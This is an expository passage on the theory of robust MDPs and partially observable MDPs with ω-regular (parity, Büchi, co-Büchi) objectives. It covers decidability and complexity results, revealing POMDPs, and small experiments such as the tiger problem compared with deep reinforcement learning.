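*Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) gives algorithms for deciding whether the agent can satisfy a parity condition almost surely. The algorithms rely only on checks of whether the agent, or the adversary, can force a positive probability of entering a given set of states at the next step. If the agent can satisfy the condition with probability arbitrarily close to 1, it can also do so with probability 1, using a strategy that needs neither memory nor randomness. For n states and largest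 priority d, the basic algorithm makes O(n^(d+2)) such checks, and a refined version makes n^O(log d), which is quasipolynomial.

In their experiments with parity conditions, an agent on a slippery grid of up to 50 by 50 cells had to alternate forever between resources on the left and right edges. The basic algorithm solved all 135 instances within the one-minute limit. The refined algorithm has a better worst case but solved only 120. For the simpler task of reaching a target, their method solved 426 of 432 instances. An earlier method, which applies to only 288 of them, solved 81.

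*Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compute the exact value when linear inequalities describe the set of possible probabilities, such as "each probability is within 0.05 of its estimate". The paper proves that both the agent and the adversary then have optimal policies that use no memory or randomness. The algorithm starts with any agent policy that uses no memory or randomness, optimal or not, and improves it in rounds.

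Evaluating a given policy takes polynomial time, because only the adversary still has choices. The algorithm uses the recursion described above, with even and odd swapped, to find the end components in which the adversary can make the largest recurring priority odd. A linear program then computes the adversary's maximum probability of reaching them.

To improve the policy, the algorithm first looks for an action whose worst-case value after one step exceeds the state's current value. This check can miss improvements. Suppose the agent tests at the start and waits during every outage in region A. The policy's value is then 0 in every state, so switching to "repair" for one step shows no gain. The algorithm therefore also checks whether the agent could satisfy the parity condition almost surely by staying among states of equal value. In region A, the agent can do this by repairing every outage.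 With the 0.05 margins on "migrate" and "test", this change raises the value at the start from 0 to 0.5. In the next round, the one-step comparison replaces "test" with "migrate", which raises the value to 0.85.

The number of rounds could be exponential in theory but was far lower in the experiments, and the algorithm needs only polynomial space. Deciding whether the value is at least a given threshold is in both NP and coNP. Uncertain probabilities make this problem at least as hard as solving parity games with an adversary and chance, a difficulty that ordinary MDPs avoid. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for these games.

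The experiments compared this algorithm with an older approach that turns the robust MDP into a game in which the adversary picks a corner of each set. The number of corners grows quickly with the number of possible next states. In randomly generated models and a warehouse model, where larger instances also had more possible next states, the older approach exceeded the two-minute limit at a few hundred states. The new algorithm handled up to about 1,200 states in the warehouse model, and it was roughly 10 to 100 times faster on the largest instances that both solved. On a slippery grid with at most three possible next states per action, the older approach was about ten times faster and solved grids with more than 10,000 cells. The new algorithm thus makes it possible to check larger models when actions have many possible next states, but the warehouse model, which has one state for each stock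 level, is still very simple.

Robust MDPs account for uncertainty about the probabilities, and about missing transitions if the sets include them. They don't account for uncertainty about the labels, because the adversary can change where an action leads but not each state's priority. If "restored" only means that a test page loads, the agent may satisfy the specification against every adversary and still leave users locked out. An engineer can add a state in which the page loads but nobody can log in, and give it an odd priority. But an agent that relies on the test page can't distinguish this state from a real restoration, so it no longer sees the state of its world. *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2026) covers robust models with such hidden states.

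## Why hidden states can make the question undecidable

An agent that relies on a test page does not see the true state of its server. The standard model for such an agent is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Even the question of whether an agent can make bad events stop with probability 1 is undecidable for POMDPs, although it is decidable for MDPs with visible states.

### Beliefs and belief supports

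A POMDP has finite sets of states and actions, like an MDP, and also a finite set of signals. When the agent takes action a in state q, it receives signal s and moves to state q′ with probability δ(q, a)(s, q′). The agent sees only its own actions and the signals, so its policy can depend only on these. But the specification applies to the hidden states, so even an observer who saw every signal of an infinite run might not know whether the run satisfied it.

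The agent's belief is the probability of each state given the actions and signals so far. If b(q) is the current probability of state q, then after action a and signal s the new probability of q′ is

b′(q′) = Σ b(q) · δ(q, a)(s, q′) / N,

where the sum runs over all states q, and N is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The belief support keeps only the states with positive probability. Its update needs no arithmetic, because q′ belongs to the new support exactly when some state in the old support can lead to q′ with signal s.

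Suppose the server has an unreliable alarm that sounds with probability 9/10 during an outage step and 1/20 during a normal step. The agent starts out certain that operation is normal, and the next step is an outage with probability 1/100.

| Signal | Probability with normal operation | Probability with an outage | New belief in an outage | New belief support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alarm | 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495 | 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 | 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 15% | {normal, outage} |
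| silence | 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405 | 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 | 0.001 / 0.9415 ≈ 0.1% | {normal, outage} |

An outage is about 145 times as likely after an alarm as after silence, but the belief support is the same in both cases. If outages last until the agent does something about them, a second alarm in a row raises the probability to 78% and a third to 98%. No number of alarms raises it to 100%, because they could all be false. If the alarm never sounded during normal operation, a single alarm would shrink the support to {outage}.

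### The belief-support MDP

A POMDP with n states can produce infinitely many beliefs but has at most 2ⁿ − 1 belief supports. Belly and colleagues start from a finite abstraction, the belief-support MDP, whose states are these supports. An action leads with equal probability to each support that some signal can produce, and each support gets the largest priority among the POMDP states it contains. Since the agent always knows its belief support, the method for visible states applies to this MDP. The method would also settle whether the POMDP has an almost-sure policy if one existed there exactly when one exists in the belief-support MDP.

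Belly and colleagues refute this with a POMDP that has two states and a single signal. It models a server that runs until a fault destroys it, and the agent cannot tell whether this has happened. Let "running" have priority 2 and "destroyed" priority 1, so that the specification requires the server to be running infinitely often. If a fault occurs with probability 1/100 at each step, the server is still running after n steps with probability (99/100)ⁿ. This tends to 0, so the specification is satisfied with probability 0. But from the first step onwards the belief support is always {running, destroyed}, whose largest priority is 2, so every run of the belief-support MDP satisfies the specification.

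Using the smallest priority in each support would correct this case but not others. The next table shows the same server with only the priorities changed.

| Priority of "running" | Priority of "destroyed" | True probability | Result with largest priority | Result with smallest priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 (wrong) | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 (wrong) | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 (wrong) |
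| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 (wrong) |

The abstraction fails because "running" stays in the support forever, although its probability tends to 0.

*Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) gives an example with a different error. Suppose the agent receives one of two machines that look alike. The sound one never crashes, while the flawed one may crash at any step. With positive probability, the agent has the sound machine and never sees a crash. But in the belief-support MDP, the support remains {sound, flawed} until there is a crash. A crash has a fixed positive probability at every step, so it almost surely happens, as if the machine were chosen at random again each time. A real agent that saw no crash would become more and more confident that its machine was sound.

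The abstraction still gives the right answer for almost-sure safety. For co-Büchi conditions, which require bad events to eventually stop, Belly and colleagues prove that an almost-sure policy in the belief-support MDP always yields one in the POMDP.

### What an algorithm can decide

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer for every input, however long it runs. A problem is EXPTIME-complete if exponential time is enough to solve it and the worst cases need that much.

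In 2008, Baier, Bertrand and Größer showed in *On Decision Problems for Probabilistic Büchi Automata* that the almost-sure question is decidable for reachability, which requires the run to reach a target at least once, and for Büchi conditions, but undecidable for co-Büchi conditions. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger later determined the exact complexity of the decidable cases. Gimbert and Oualhadj (2010) proved a result in *Probabilistic Automata on Finite words* that implies limit-sure reachability is undecidable. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) had already shown in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that the value cannot be computed.

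| Question | Specification | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost sure | safety | EXPTIME-complete | older work on games, cited by Chatterjee and colleagues |
| almost sure | reachability, Büchi | EXPTIME-complete | Baier and colleagues (algorithm), Chatterjee and colleagues (lower bound) |
| almost sure | co-Büchi, parity | undecidable | Baier and colleagues |
| positive probability | reachability | easy, by searching for a path | Chatterjee and colleagues |
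| positive probability | safety, co-Büchi | EXPTIME-complete | Chatterjee and colleagues |
| positive probability | Büchi, parity | undecidable | Baier and colleagues |
| limit sure | reachability | undecidable | Gimbert and Oualhadj |
| value | reachability | undecidable, even approximately | Madani and colleagues |

The limit-sure and value results also hold for Büchi, co-Büchi and parity conditions, because one can turn the target into a state the run never leaves.

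Baier and colleagues show that Büchi conditions stay decidable by reducing them to reachability. They add a final state, and whenever the run leaves a good state, it moves to the final state with probability 1/2. If good states keep occurring, the run almost surely reaches the final state, but if they may stop occurring, it may never do so. The agent can therefore almost surely reach the final state exactly when it can almost surely visit good states infinitely often. A co-Büchi condition is much harder because it allows only finitely many mistakes, whereas a Büchi condition allows any number between good states.

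### How a POMDP encodes an undecidable problem

Suppose the server starts with a hidden fault. Every step with a fault has priority 1 and every other step has priority 0, so the specification requires the server to be free of faults from some point on. The agent receives no informative signals and has two actions:

- "Flush" writes pending data to disk. It succeeds with probability 1/2, and further flushes then change nothing.
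- "Reset" removes a fault with probability 1/2. If there is no fault but data are still pending, it causes one. New data are pending after every reset.

The agent can never stop resetting, because after k resets the original fault remains with probability at least (1/2)ᵏ, and if the agent stopped, the fault might stay forever. But resetting a healthy server after n flushes causes a fault with probability (1/2)ⁿ, so if n stays fixed, the agent almost surely causes infinitely many faults.

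The remedy for forced restarts also works here. The agent flushes k times before the k-th reset, so it causes at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 fault on average. The number of faults is therefore almost surely finite, and later resets almost surely remove the last fault. The agent is never certain before a reset that the data are on disk, but coming closer to certainty each time is enough to satisfy the specification with probability 1.

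Whether an agent can come arbitrarily close to certainty is undecidable in general. A probabilistic automaton reads a finite word and moves at random from state to state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and letter. Its probability of accepting the word is the probability that it finishes in an accepting state. The value-1 problem is to decide whether a given automaton accepts some words with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Flushing is a simple example with one letter and two states. The automaton accepts a word of n letters with probability 1 − (1/2)ⁿ, which gets arbitrarily close to 1 as n grows but never reaches it.

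Any probabilistic automaton can take the place of flushing. Each letter of its alphabet becomes an action, and each reset restarts the automaton. Resetting a healthy server is harmless only if the automaton is in an accepting state.

- If the answer to the value-1 problem is yes, the agent can prepare for the k-th reset with a word that the automaton accepts with probability at least 1 − (1/2)ᵏ. The argument for flushing then applies unchanged.
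- If the answer is no, there is some ε > 0 such that every reset of a healthy server causes a fault with probability at least ε. An agent that resets infinitely often almost surely has faults infinitely often, and one that stops may leave a fault in place forever.

The agent can therefore satisfy the specification almost surely exactly when the answer to the value-1 problem is yes. An algorithm for almost-sure co-Büchi conditions would solve that problem, which Gimbert and Oualhadj proved undecidable. Limit-sure reachability is also undecidable, because when the agent only has to choose a word and then stop in an accepting state, the limit-sure question is the value-1 problem itself.

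Part of the difficulty is that exact probabilities matter. In an MDP with visible states, whether a policy with finite memory satisfies a specification almost surely depends only on which transitions are possible. Consider instead an agent that makes two resets after one flush each, then four after two flushes each, then eight after three, and so on. If a flush fails with probability λ, the expected number of faults caused is at most

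2λ + 4λ² + 8λ³ + …

For λ = 0.4 this sum is 4, and the schedule works. For λ = 0.5 it is infinite, and faults almost surely keep recurring. The example adapts a calculation by Baier and colleagues.

This agent could add flushes more quickly. Baier and colleagues' undecidability proof rules out that remedy by using two automata with conflicting requirements. One requires waits k₁, k₂, … long enough that the sum of x^kᵢ is finite, where x is the probability that the best available word fails. The other requires waits short enough that the sum of (1 − ε)^kᵢ is infinite, for a fixed ε below 1/2. Some schedule meets both requirements if x is below ε, but none does if x is at least 1 − ε.

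Suppose an automaton is guaranteed either to accept some word with probability at least 1 − ε or to accept every word with probability at most ε. No algorithm can always determine which is true, a result that Baier and colleagues take from later work by Madani, Hanks and Condon. With ε = 0.01, this means no algorithm can reliably distinguish a POMDP in which the agent can succeed 99% of the time from one in which it can succeed at most 1% of the time.

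These theorems rule out a method that works for all POMDPs, but many individual cases are easy, and some whole classes are decidable. *Deciding the value 1 problem for probabilistic leaktight automata* (Fijalkow, Gimbert and colleagues, 2015) covers one such class. Another consists of POMDPs whose signals sometimes reveal the exact state.

### Policies with finite memory

The agent that flushes k times before the k-th reset needs infinite memory. If only finite-memory policies are allowed, the almost-sure question becomes decidable, and *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* proves that it is EXPTIME-complete for all parity conditions.

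A finite-memory policy and a POMDP together form a finite Markov chain, so the exact probabilities no longer matter.

The remaining problem is that a policy could have any finite amount of memory. The proof takes an arbitrary successful policy and merges memory states that agree on three things:

- the belief support;
- which hidden states, combined with this memory state, the run would almost surely revisit forever;
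- which sets of priorities could end up recurring from each hidden state.

In each merged memory state, the new policy chooses at random among all the actions the old policy might have taken in any of the original memory states. The new policy still satisfies the parity condition almost surely. For a POMDP with n states and d priorities, it needs at most 2^(3·d·n) memory states, or 2^(6n) for a co-Büchi condition. With ten POMDP states, the co-Büchi bound is 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸. Better proofs could lower these numbers, but the bounds would still be exponential because even reachability can require exponentially many memory states. Remembering only the belief support is not always enough, because in some POMDPs with a co-Büchi condition a finite-memory policy succeeds but no policy based on the support alone does.

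Restricting policies to finite memory changes some answers. For the server with the hidden fault, the algorithm reports that no suitable policy exists, although one with infinite memory does. The paper defends the restriction by correctly noting that any controller one can build has finite memory, but the result can be too strict. An agent that always flushes 20 times causes a fault in only about one in a million resets of a healthy server, yet it violates the specification with probability 1, just like an agent that never flushes.

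Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing POMDPs*, note that the other two questions, limit-sure and quantitative analysis, remain undecidable even when the agent is restricted to finite memory. The value-1 problem is about finite words, and an agent needs only finite memory to store any one of them.

Exponential-time methods can still be practical. In *Qualitative Analysis of POMDPs with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotics Applications* (2014), Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues implemented the finite-memory method and tested it on standard planning problems. They first convert the parity condition into a co-Büchi condition, so they don't need the third item in the list above. They also store the second item only for states in the current belief support. The running time is then exponential in the size of the largest support that can arise, rather than in the number of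 states.

| Problem | Task | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| space shuttle, largest version | supply two stations in turn forever, and bump into them only finitely often | 15 | 1 second |
| rover, largest version | keep refuelling by sampling rocks, only some of which are good | 3,921 | 15 seconds |
| second office hallway | visit areas A and D infinitely often, B and C only finitely often | 276 | 20 seconds |
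| maze B | same as for the hallway | 258 | 11 minutes |

The hallway and the maze are about the same size and have the same task, but the maze took 33 times as long. In the hallway the robot can sense adjacent walls, whereas in the maze it gets no feedback outside a few marked areas, so many more positions remain possible. Without the two shortcuts, the program could not solve any of the examples. The results are encouraging for agents that are usually unsure which of a few states they are in, but the largest problem has fewer than 4,000 states, and the method becomes inefficient when belief supports are large.

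### Unknown probabilities as well

A designer rarely knows exactly how unreliable an alarm is. If the probability of a false alarm is between 0.02 and 0.1, the belief in an outage after the first alarm could be from 8% to 31%. A robust POMDP, like a robust MDP, lets an adversary choose the probabilities. The adversary may observe the state or receive only its own signals.

Latha, Reji and colleagues (August 2026) show in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* that robust POMDPs are equivalent to two-player games with chance and hidden states. They assume that each set of possible distributions has finitely many corners and that the adversary can choose separately for each state and action. To turn a robust POMDP into a game, they let the adversary pick a corner after each of the agent's actions, as in the older approach to robust MDPs.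 For example, the adversary can produce any false-alarm rate between 0.02 and 0.1 by randomising between the corners for those two rates. They also give the more difficult conversion from games to robust POMDPs. Because both conversions are efficient, algorithms and impossibility results for games carry over to robust POMDPs.

| Specification | Sure | Almost sure, adversary sees the state | Almost sure, adversary sees only signals | Limit sure | Value |
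|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safety | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |
| reachability, Büchi | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | open | undecidable | undecidable |
| co-Büchi, parity | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

If the adversary sees the state, the almost-sure results are the same as for ordinary POMDPs, so unknown probabilities do not raise the question's complexity class. The sure question is decidable even for parity conditions, because a sure guarantee never depends on evidence that only approaches certainty. Undecidability therefore arises only when states are hidden and the guarantee also relies on chance. However, no policy for the server with the hidden fault gives a sure guarantee, because every reset might fail.

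The open cases are almost-sure reachability and Büchi conditions when neither side sees the state. Nobody knows whether an algorithm exists for them, and by the equivalence this question is the same as a well-known open problem about games. A designer can avoid the problem by assuming that the adversary sees everything. A policy that succeeds against such an adversary also succeeds against one that sees less, but the assumption may rule out policies that would have worked.

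## Agents whose hidden state is sometimes revealed

The proof that almost-sure co-Büchi conditions are undecidable relies on an agent that comes ever closer to certainty without reaching it. Belly and colleagues asked what changes if the agent becomes certain from time to time. They call such a moment a revelation, when the agent's actions and signals so far leave only one possible state, so its belief support has a single member.

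### Weak and strong revelation

They study two versions of the assumption.

- A POMDP is weakly revealing if, under every policy, infinitely many revelations almost surely occur.
- A POMDP is strongly revealing if every transition may announce the new state. Whenever action a can lead from q to q′, it must be able to do so with a signal that occurs only when the new state is q′.

A server that occasionally resets to a fixed starting state and logs each reset is weakly revealing. If an automatic inspection also reports the server's exact state after each step with probability 1/1000, the server is strongly revealing, however poor its other signals are. Every strongly revealing model is also weakly revealing, because each step has at least some fixed chance of revealing the state.

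An inspection that the agent has to request does not by itself make a model weakly revealing, because the definition must hold under every policy, including policies that never request the inspection.

Testing for strong revelation takes polynomial time, since it only requires checking each transition, but testing for weak revelation is EXPTIME-complete. A POMDP fails the weak test exactly when, after some revelation, some policy has a positive probability of never getting another one. The algorithm checks this with a game whose positions record both which states the agent considers possible and which state it might actually be in.

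Weak revelation also guarantees little about how soon a revelation comes. In a POMDP with n states whose smallest non-zero probability is β, a revelation comes within 2ⁿ − 1 steps with probability at least β^(2ⁿ − 1). With five states and β = 1/100, this lower bound is 10⁻⁶² within 31 steps. Most models will do far better, but Belly and colleagues construct one with 22 states and 20 signals in which the first revelation takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 steps, or about a million. Its belief support works like a binary counter. The right signal lowers the count by one, and a wrong one can reset it to its maximum.

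### Why a support takes its largest priority

Without revelations, giving each belief support the largest priority among its states can produce the wrong answer, as in the example of the server that a fault eventually destroys. Under weak revelation, a policy that succeeds almost surely in the belief-support MDP also succeeds almost surely in the POMDP, for every parity condition.

1. The policy can be memoryless in the belief-support MDP, so its choices depend only on the current support.
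2. When a revelation shows state q, the support is {q} and the agent's belief gives q probability 1. What follows therefore has the same probabilities as after every earlier revelation of q.
3. Revelations occur infinitely often and there are finitely many states, so some state q is revealed infinitely often.
4. Consider any state in any support that the policy can reach from {q}. After each revelation of q, the run has the same positive probability of visiting that state, so it almost surely visits it infinitely often.
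5. The largest recurring priority among the hidden states is therefore the largest one in the recurring supports, which is even because the policy succeeds in the belief-support MDP.

Using the smallest priority would be wrong here, because if the support {outage, restored} recurs in this way, service returns infinitely often and priority 2 should count.

Revelations also simplify the agent's strategy for the server with a hidden fault. Without informative signals, the agent had to flush k times before the k-th reset. Suppose now that after each step, with probability 1/1000, an inspection reveals the exact state. The agent no longer needs to count. It can flush until an inspection, reset only if the inspection shows a fault, and flush forever once an inspection shows none. Resetting a faulty server never causes a new fault, and each reset removes the old one with probability 1/2, so the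 faults almost surely end.

### What becomes decidable

The method also has to find a policy whenever one exists, and this is where the two kinds of revelation differ.

| Question | All POMDPs | Weakly revealing | Strongly revealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost sure, priorities 0 to 2 | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| almost sure, priorities 1 to 3 or a wider range | undecidable | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |
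| limit sure, reachability | undecidable | undecidable | in EXPTIME |
| almost sure against an opponent, priorities 0 and 1 | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

Priorities 0 to 2 cover both Büchi and co-Büchi conditions, and weak revelation is enough for them. To see why, suppose some policy succeeds in the POMDP, and let q be a state revealed infinitely often under that policy. There are two cases.

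- The agent can almost surely avoid priority 1 from q onwards. It can then do so in the belief-support MDP too, by avoiding every support that contains such a state.
- It cannot. A fact about safety in POMDPs then helps: if no policy avoids the bad states with probability 1, no policy comes arbitrarily close to it either. Every visit to q therefore carries at least some fixed chance of a later priority 1, and priority 1 recurs. Since the policy succeeds, priority 2 must recur as well. The belief-support MDP then has an end component that contains {q} and a support with priority 2, and no larger priority exists to spoil it.

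With priority 3 the last step fails, because the agent may have to keep visiting priority 2 while making priority 3 ever less likely.

In the decidable cases, the answer depends only on which transitions and signals are possible, since the belief-support MDP ignores the original probabilities. An engineer who does not know the probability of an inspection can still run the check, as long as that probability is fixed and nonzero, and the resulting policy works for all such values. But for the server with the hidden fault and no inspections, whether a given schedule of flushes worked depended on the exact failure rate.

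The policy needs to store only the current belief support, but Belly and colleagues use the binary counter to show that some weakly revealing POMDPs still require exponential memory.

### An agent that must wait longer every round

The boundary at priority 3 comes from a small example by Belly and colleagues. In the server version, a disk check that the agent cannot see runs during an outage. Restarting after the check finishes restores service, but restarting before then corrupts the data.

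| State | Priority | Action | Next state and signal, with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| outage | 1 | any | outage, "starting" 1/2; check unfinished, "running" 1/4; check finished, "running" 1/4 |
| check unfinished | 1 | wait | outage, "starting" 1/2; check unfinished, "running" 1/4; check finished, "running" 1/4 |
| check finished | 1 | wait | outage, "starting" 1/2; check finished, "running" 1/2 |
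| check unfinished | 1 | restart | corrupted, "restarted" 1 |
| check finished | 1 | restart | restored, "restarted" 1 |
| restored | 2 | any | outage, "starting" 1 |
| corrupted | 3 | any | outage, "starting" 1 |

The model is weakly revealing because the state "outage" recurs under every policy and the signal "starting" reveals it. The only belief supports reachable from an outage are {outage}, {check unfinished, check finished} and {restored, corrupted}, with largest priorities 1, 1 and 3. All three are odd, so every policy has probability 0 of satisfying the parity condition in the belief-support MDP.

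The agent can nevertheless succeed with probability 1. While it waits, each step produces "running" with probability 1/2, whether or not the check has finished. The probability of n such signals in a row with the check still unfinished is (1/4)ⁿ, so after n signals the probability that it is unfinished is

(1/4)ⁿ / (1/2)ⁿ = 1/2ⁿ.

In round n, the agent waits until it has received n "running" signals in a row and then restarts. Such a sequence eventually occurs almost surely, so every round almost surely ends. The restart corrupts the data with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the expected number of corruptions over all rounds is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Corruption therefore almost surely occurs only finitely often. Each round restores service with probability at least 1/2, so priority 2 recurs and the run satisfies the parity condition.

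No agent with finite memory can do this. Such an agent has to keep restarting, since otherwise only priority 1 recurs. But it cannot keep lengthening its waits, so corruption almost surely recurs. For example, an agent that always waits for ten signals keeps corrupting the data, on average in one restart out of 1,024.

The successful policy would be useless to anyone running a server. Waiting for n identical results of a fair coin takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 tosses on average, so round 10 takes about 2,000 steps and round 20 about two million. The agent keeps the number of corruptions finite by letting outages grow without limit, which finitary parity excludes.

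To prove undecidability, Belly and colleagues replace the disk check with an arbitrary probabilistic automaton and keep the 1/2 probability that a step returns to the start. The agent can then succeed almost surely if and only if the answer to the undecidable value-1 problem is yes. Even the question of whether the agent can succeed with positive probability is undecidable. If "restored" and "corrupted" become final states that the agent can see, the same construction shows that limit-sure reachability remains undecidable under weak revelation.

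### What strong revelation adds

The disk-check model is not strongly revealing, because no signal indicates that the check has finished. If such a signal occurred even once in a thousand steps, the agent could wait for it and never corrupt anything.

The general proof uses the same idea. Suppose some policy succeeds in a strongly revealing POMDP. With probability 1, the hidden states and actions that occur infinitely often form an end component of the underlying MDP (the same model with visible states), and the largest priority in this component is even. From a revealed state in the component, the agent follows a path to a state with that priority, continuing as long as each step reveals the current state. If a step reveals nothing, the agent switches to a cautious policy that keeps every state it might be in inside the component until the next revelation, then tries again. Each attempt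 succeeds with at least a fixed positive probability, so infinitely many succeed with probability 1.

A cautious policy must exist. Otherwise, each time the original policy took the same action in the same state, it would have had at least some fixed probability of leaving the component, so it could not have stayed there forever.

Revelations no longer suffice for decidability once an opponent chooses some of the moves. Belly and colleagues prove that almost-sure co-Büchi conditions are undecidable in strongly revealing games, even if both players receive the same signals. In their construction, a player who guesses the current state restarts the game if right and loses if wrong. After a revelation, either player can safely restart the game, so the revelation gives neither a lasting advantage. They point to earlier work by Berwanger and Mathew, which shows that even parity games are decidable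 under the stronger assumption that a revelation surely occurs within a bounded number of steps.

### The tiger experiment

Belly and colleagues implemented their algorithm and compared it with deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error to collect rewards. They used a version of the tiger problem, a standard POMDP from 1994. A tiger is behind one of two doors, and the agent can listen or open a door. Each time it listens, it receives one of three kinds of signal:

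- a hint towards the correct side, with probability 0.80;
- a hint towards the wrong side, with probability 0.15;
- a signal that reveals the tiger's position for certain, with probability 0.05.

The original problem has no certain signals. Opening the safe door leads to a permanent victory state with priority 2, and opening the other door leads to a permanent death state. Death and both listening states have priority 1, so the agent satisfies the specification exactly when it reaches victory.

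The almost-sure policy is to listen until a signal identifies the safe door with certainty, then open that door. This takes 20 listening steps on average, and the agent is still listening after 100 steps with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. An agent that needs only high confidence could stop much earlier. Each hint multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.15, or about 5.3, so a lead of three hints for one side makes the agent 99.3% sure, and it usually reaches that lead within five steps. Requiring probability 1 removes the remaining 0.7% risk of death but makes the wait roughly four times as long.

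Belly and colleagues compared the exact algorithm with the Stable-Baselines implementations of A2C, DQN and PPO, three widely used learning algorithms. They trained each for 10,000 steps with default settings, a reward of 100 for a good event and −1 for a bad one. The networks received the current belief support as input, which is all that the exact algorithm uses. Each policy then ran in 500 simulations of 500 steps, always taking the action its network ranked highest. The score at each step was the time since the last bad event that no good event had yet trumped, so lower was better. None of the three matched the exact algorithm, even after moderate effort to tune the rewards and settings.

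The difficulty more likely lay in the training than in the rewards, since 10,000 steps is short for deep reinforcement learning. The rewards seem to favor listening. Listening until certain loses about 20 points on average and then earns at least 100, while guessing immediately halves the chance of winning.

The task is also tiny. Before a door opens, the belief support can only be {left, right}, {left} or {right}, and there are three actions, so one could try all 27 deterministic policies. Off-the-shelf networks did worse than an exact method on this problem, which is a fair warning against using them with default settings. But the result is only weak evidence of what well-tuned learning could achieve, and no evidence about larger environments, where the exact method may be too slow to run. At any given step, the score also cannot distinguish an agent that is still listening from one that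 is already dead, since neither has had a good event. In 2025 Belly and colleagues were still extending the experiments for a journal version.

### Adding revelations to any POMDP

The theorems are also useful for POMDPs that are not revealing. Any POMDP becomes strongly revealing if each transition has a small probability of producing a signal that reveals the new state. An algorithm can then decide whether the modified POMDP has an almost-sure policy. If it has none, neither does the original, because an agent can ignore the extra information. Belly and colleagues call this an "optimistic semantics" for POMDPs.

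A positive answer for the model with added revelations does not guarantee a positive answer for the original. For example, in a version of the tiger problem where no signal is conclusive, the agent can win with probability 1 if revelations are added. Without them, it can bring its chance of winning as close to 1 as it likes by listening longer, but some doubt always remains when it opens a door.

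A cruder optimistic test lets the agent see every state, which turns the POMDP into an ordinary MDP. Belly and colleagues give an example in which this test misses a failure. A crash damages one of two disks, and the agent has only the next step to replace the damaged one. An agent that sees every state always succeeds, but if revelations are only occasional, there may be none at that moment, so no almost-sure policy exists. The test with occasional revelations therefore proves that the original task is impossible, which the MDP test cannot do.

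They recommend solving the MDP first, since this takes only polynomial time. If the MDP has no almost-sure policy, neither does the original problem. Otherwise, the exponential-time test with added revelations may still rule one out. If both tests find an almost-sure policy, it remains unknown whether the original problem has one.

### Probabilities and long-run averages

If an agent cannot succeed with probability 1, its designer will want to know how close to 1 the probability can get. This limit is called the value. *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi et al., November 2025) proves that an algorithm can approximate the value of any parity condition in a strongly revealing POMDP to any desired accuracy in exponential time. For general POMDPs, such approximation is impossible even for reachability.

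As with visible states, the problem reduces to reachability. The value is the highest probability the agent can achieve of having a state revealed from which it can succeed almost surely. The algorithm first finds these states. It then calculates how many steps it must look ahead for the desired accuracy and computes the probability for a finite selection of beliefs.

They also prove that an optimal policy always exists, so the agent can attain the value, not just approach it. If the value is 1, some policy succeeds with probability 1, so the limit-sure and almost-sure questions have the same answer. This result depends on the revelations, because the tiger problem without signals that reveal the state with certainty has value 1 but no policy that attains it.

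That problem belongs to a different class that also permits approximation. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) considers models in which the current state, the action and the signal together determine the next state. Each possible state then has at most one successor for a given signal, so the belief support never grows. The paper shows that an algorithm can approximate the highest probability of reaching a target in these models, which include an episodic version of the original tiger problem. The algorithm takes triply exponential time, according to Pérez and Vandenhove's seminar slides, *Partially Observable MDPs* (2026), so for now it is mainly of theoretical interest.

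Pérez and Vandenhove also listed long-run averages in revealing POMDPs as an open problem. The agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and aims for a high average over unlimited time. If the reward is 1 for each step when the server is up and 0 otherwise, the average is the share of time that the server is up, which the parity condition does not measure.

Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie showed in *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (September 2026) that approximating the best long-run average is EXPTIME-complete for strongly revealing POMDPs. No algorithm can do this for POMDPs in general.

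1. It finds the maximal end components of the belief-support MDP. Within each, the best average that the agent can secure by staying there does not depend on its initial belief, because it can wait for a revelation and then steer towards any state that it wants to see revealed. The steps spent on this do not affect the long-run average.
2. It replaces staying forever with a single bet. Whenever a revelation shows a state, the agent may commit to a component that contains it, and it wins with a probability equal to that component's average. For instance, committing to a region where the server can be up 98% of the time wins with probability 0.98.
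3. It computes the highest probability of winning such a bet, using the 2025 algorithm for reachability.

Approximating the best average with an error below 1/2 is also EXPTIME-hard. The hardness proof constructs POMDPs whose best average is either exactly 0 or exactly 1, and any such approximation would distinguish the two cases, which is itself EXPTIME-hard.

### Whether real agents get revelations

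Belly and colleagues conjecture that revelations are common in practice, and give visible resets as the standard example, but leave the investigation to future work. Asadi and colleagues give a more specific example, a system described by several variables, each with its own sensor that reports either the exact value or nothing. If the sensors fail independently, there is always some chance that all of them report at once, so the model is strongly revealing. Asadi and colleagues suggest using their algorithm to decide whether better sensors are worth buying, by comparing the gain in the long-run average with the extra cost.

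Such complete reports can be very rare. If each sensor works 90% of the time, ten sensors all report in about 35% of steps, but a hundred all report only about once in 38,000 steps. The decidability results hold in both cases, but an agent with a hundred sensors may be of little use if it has to wait for a complete report.

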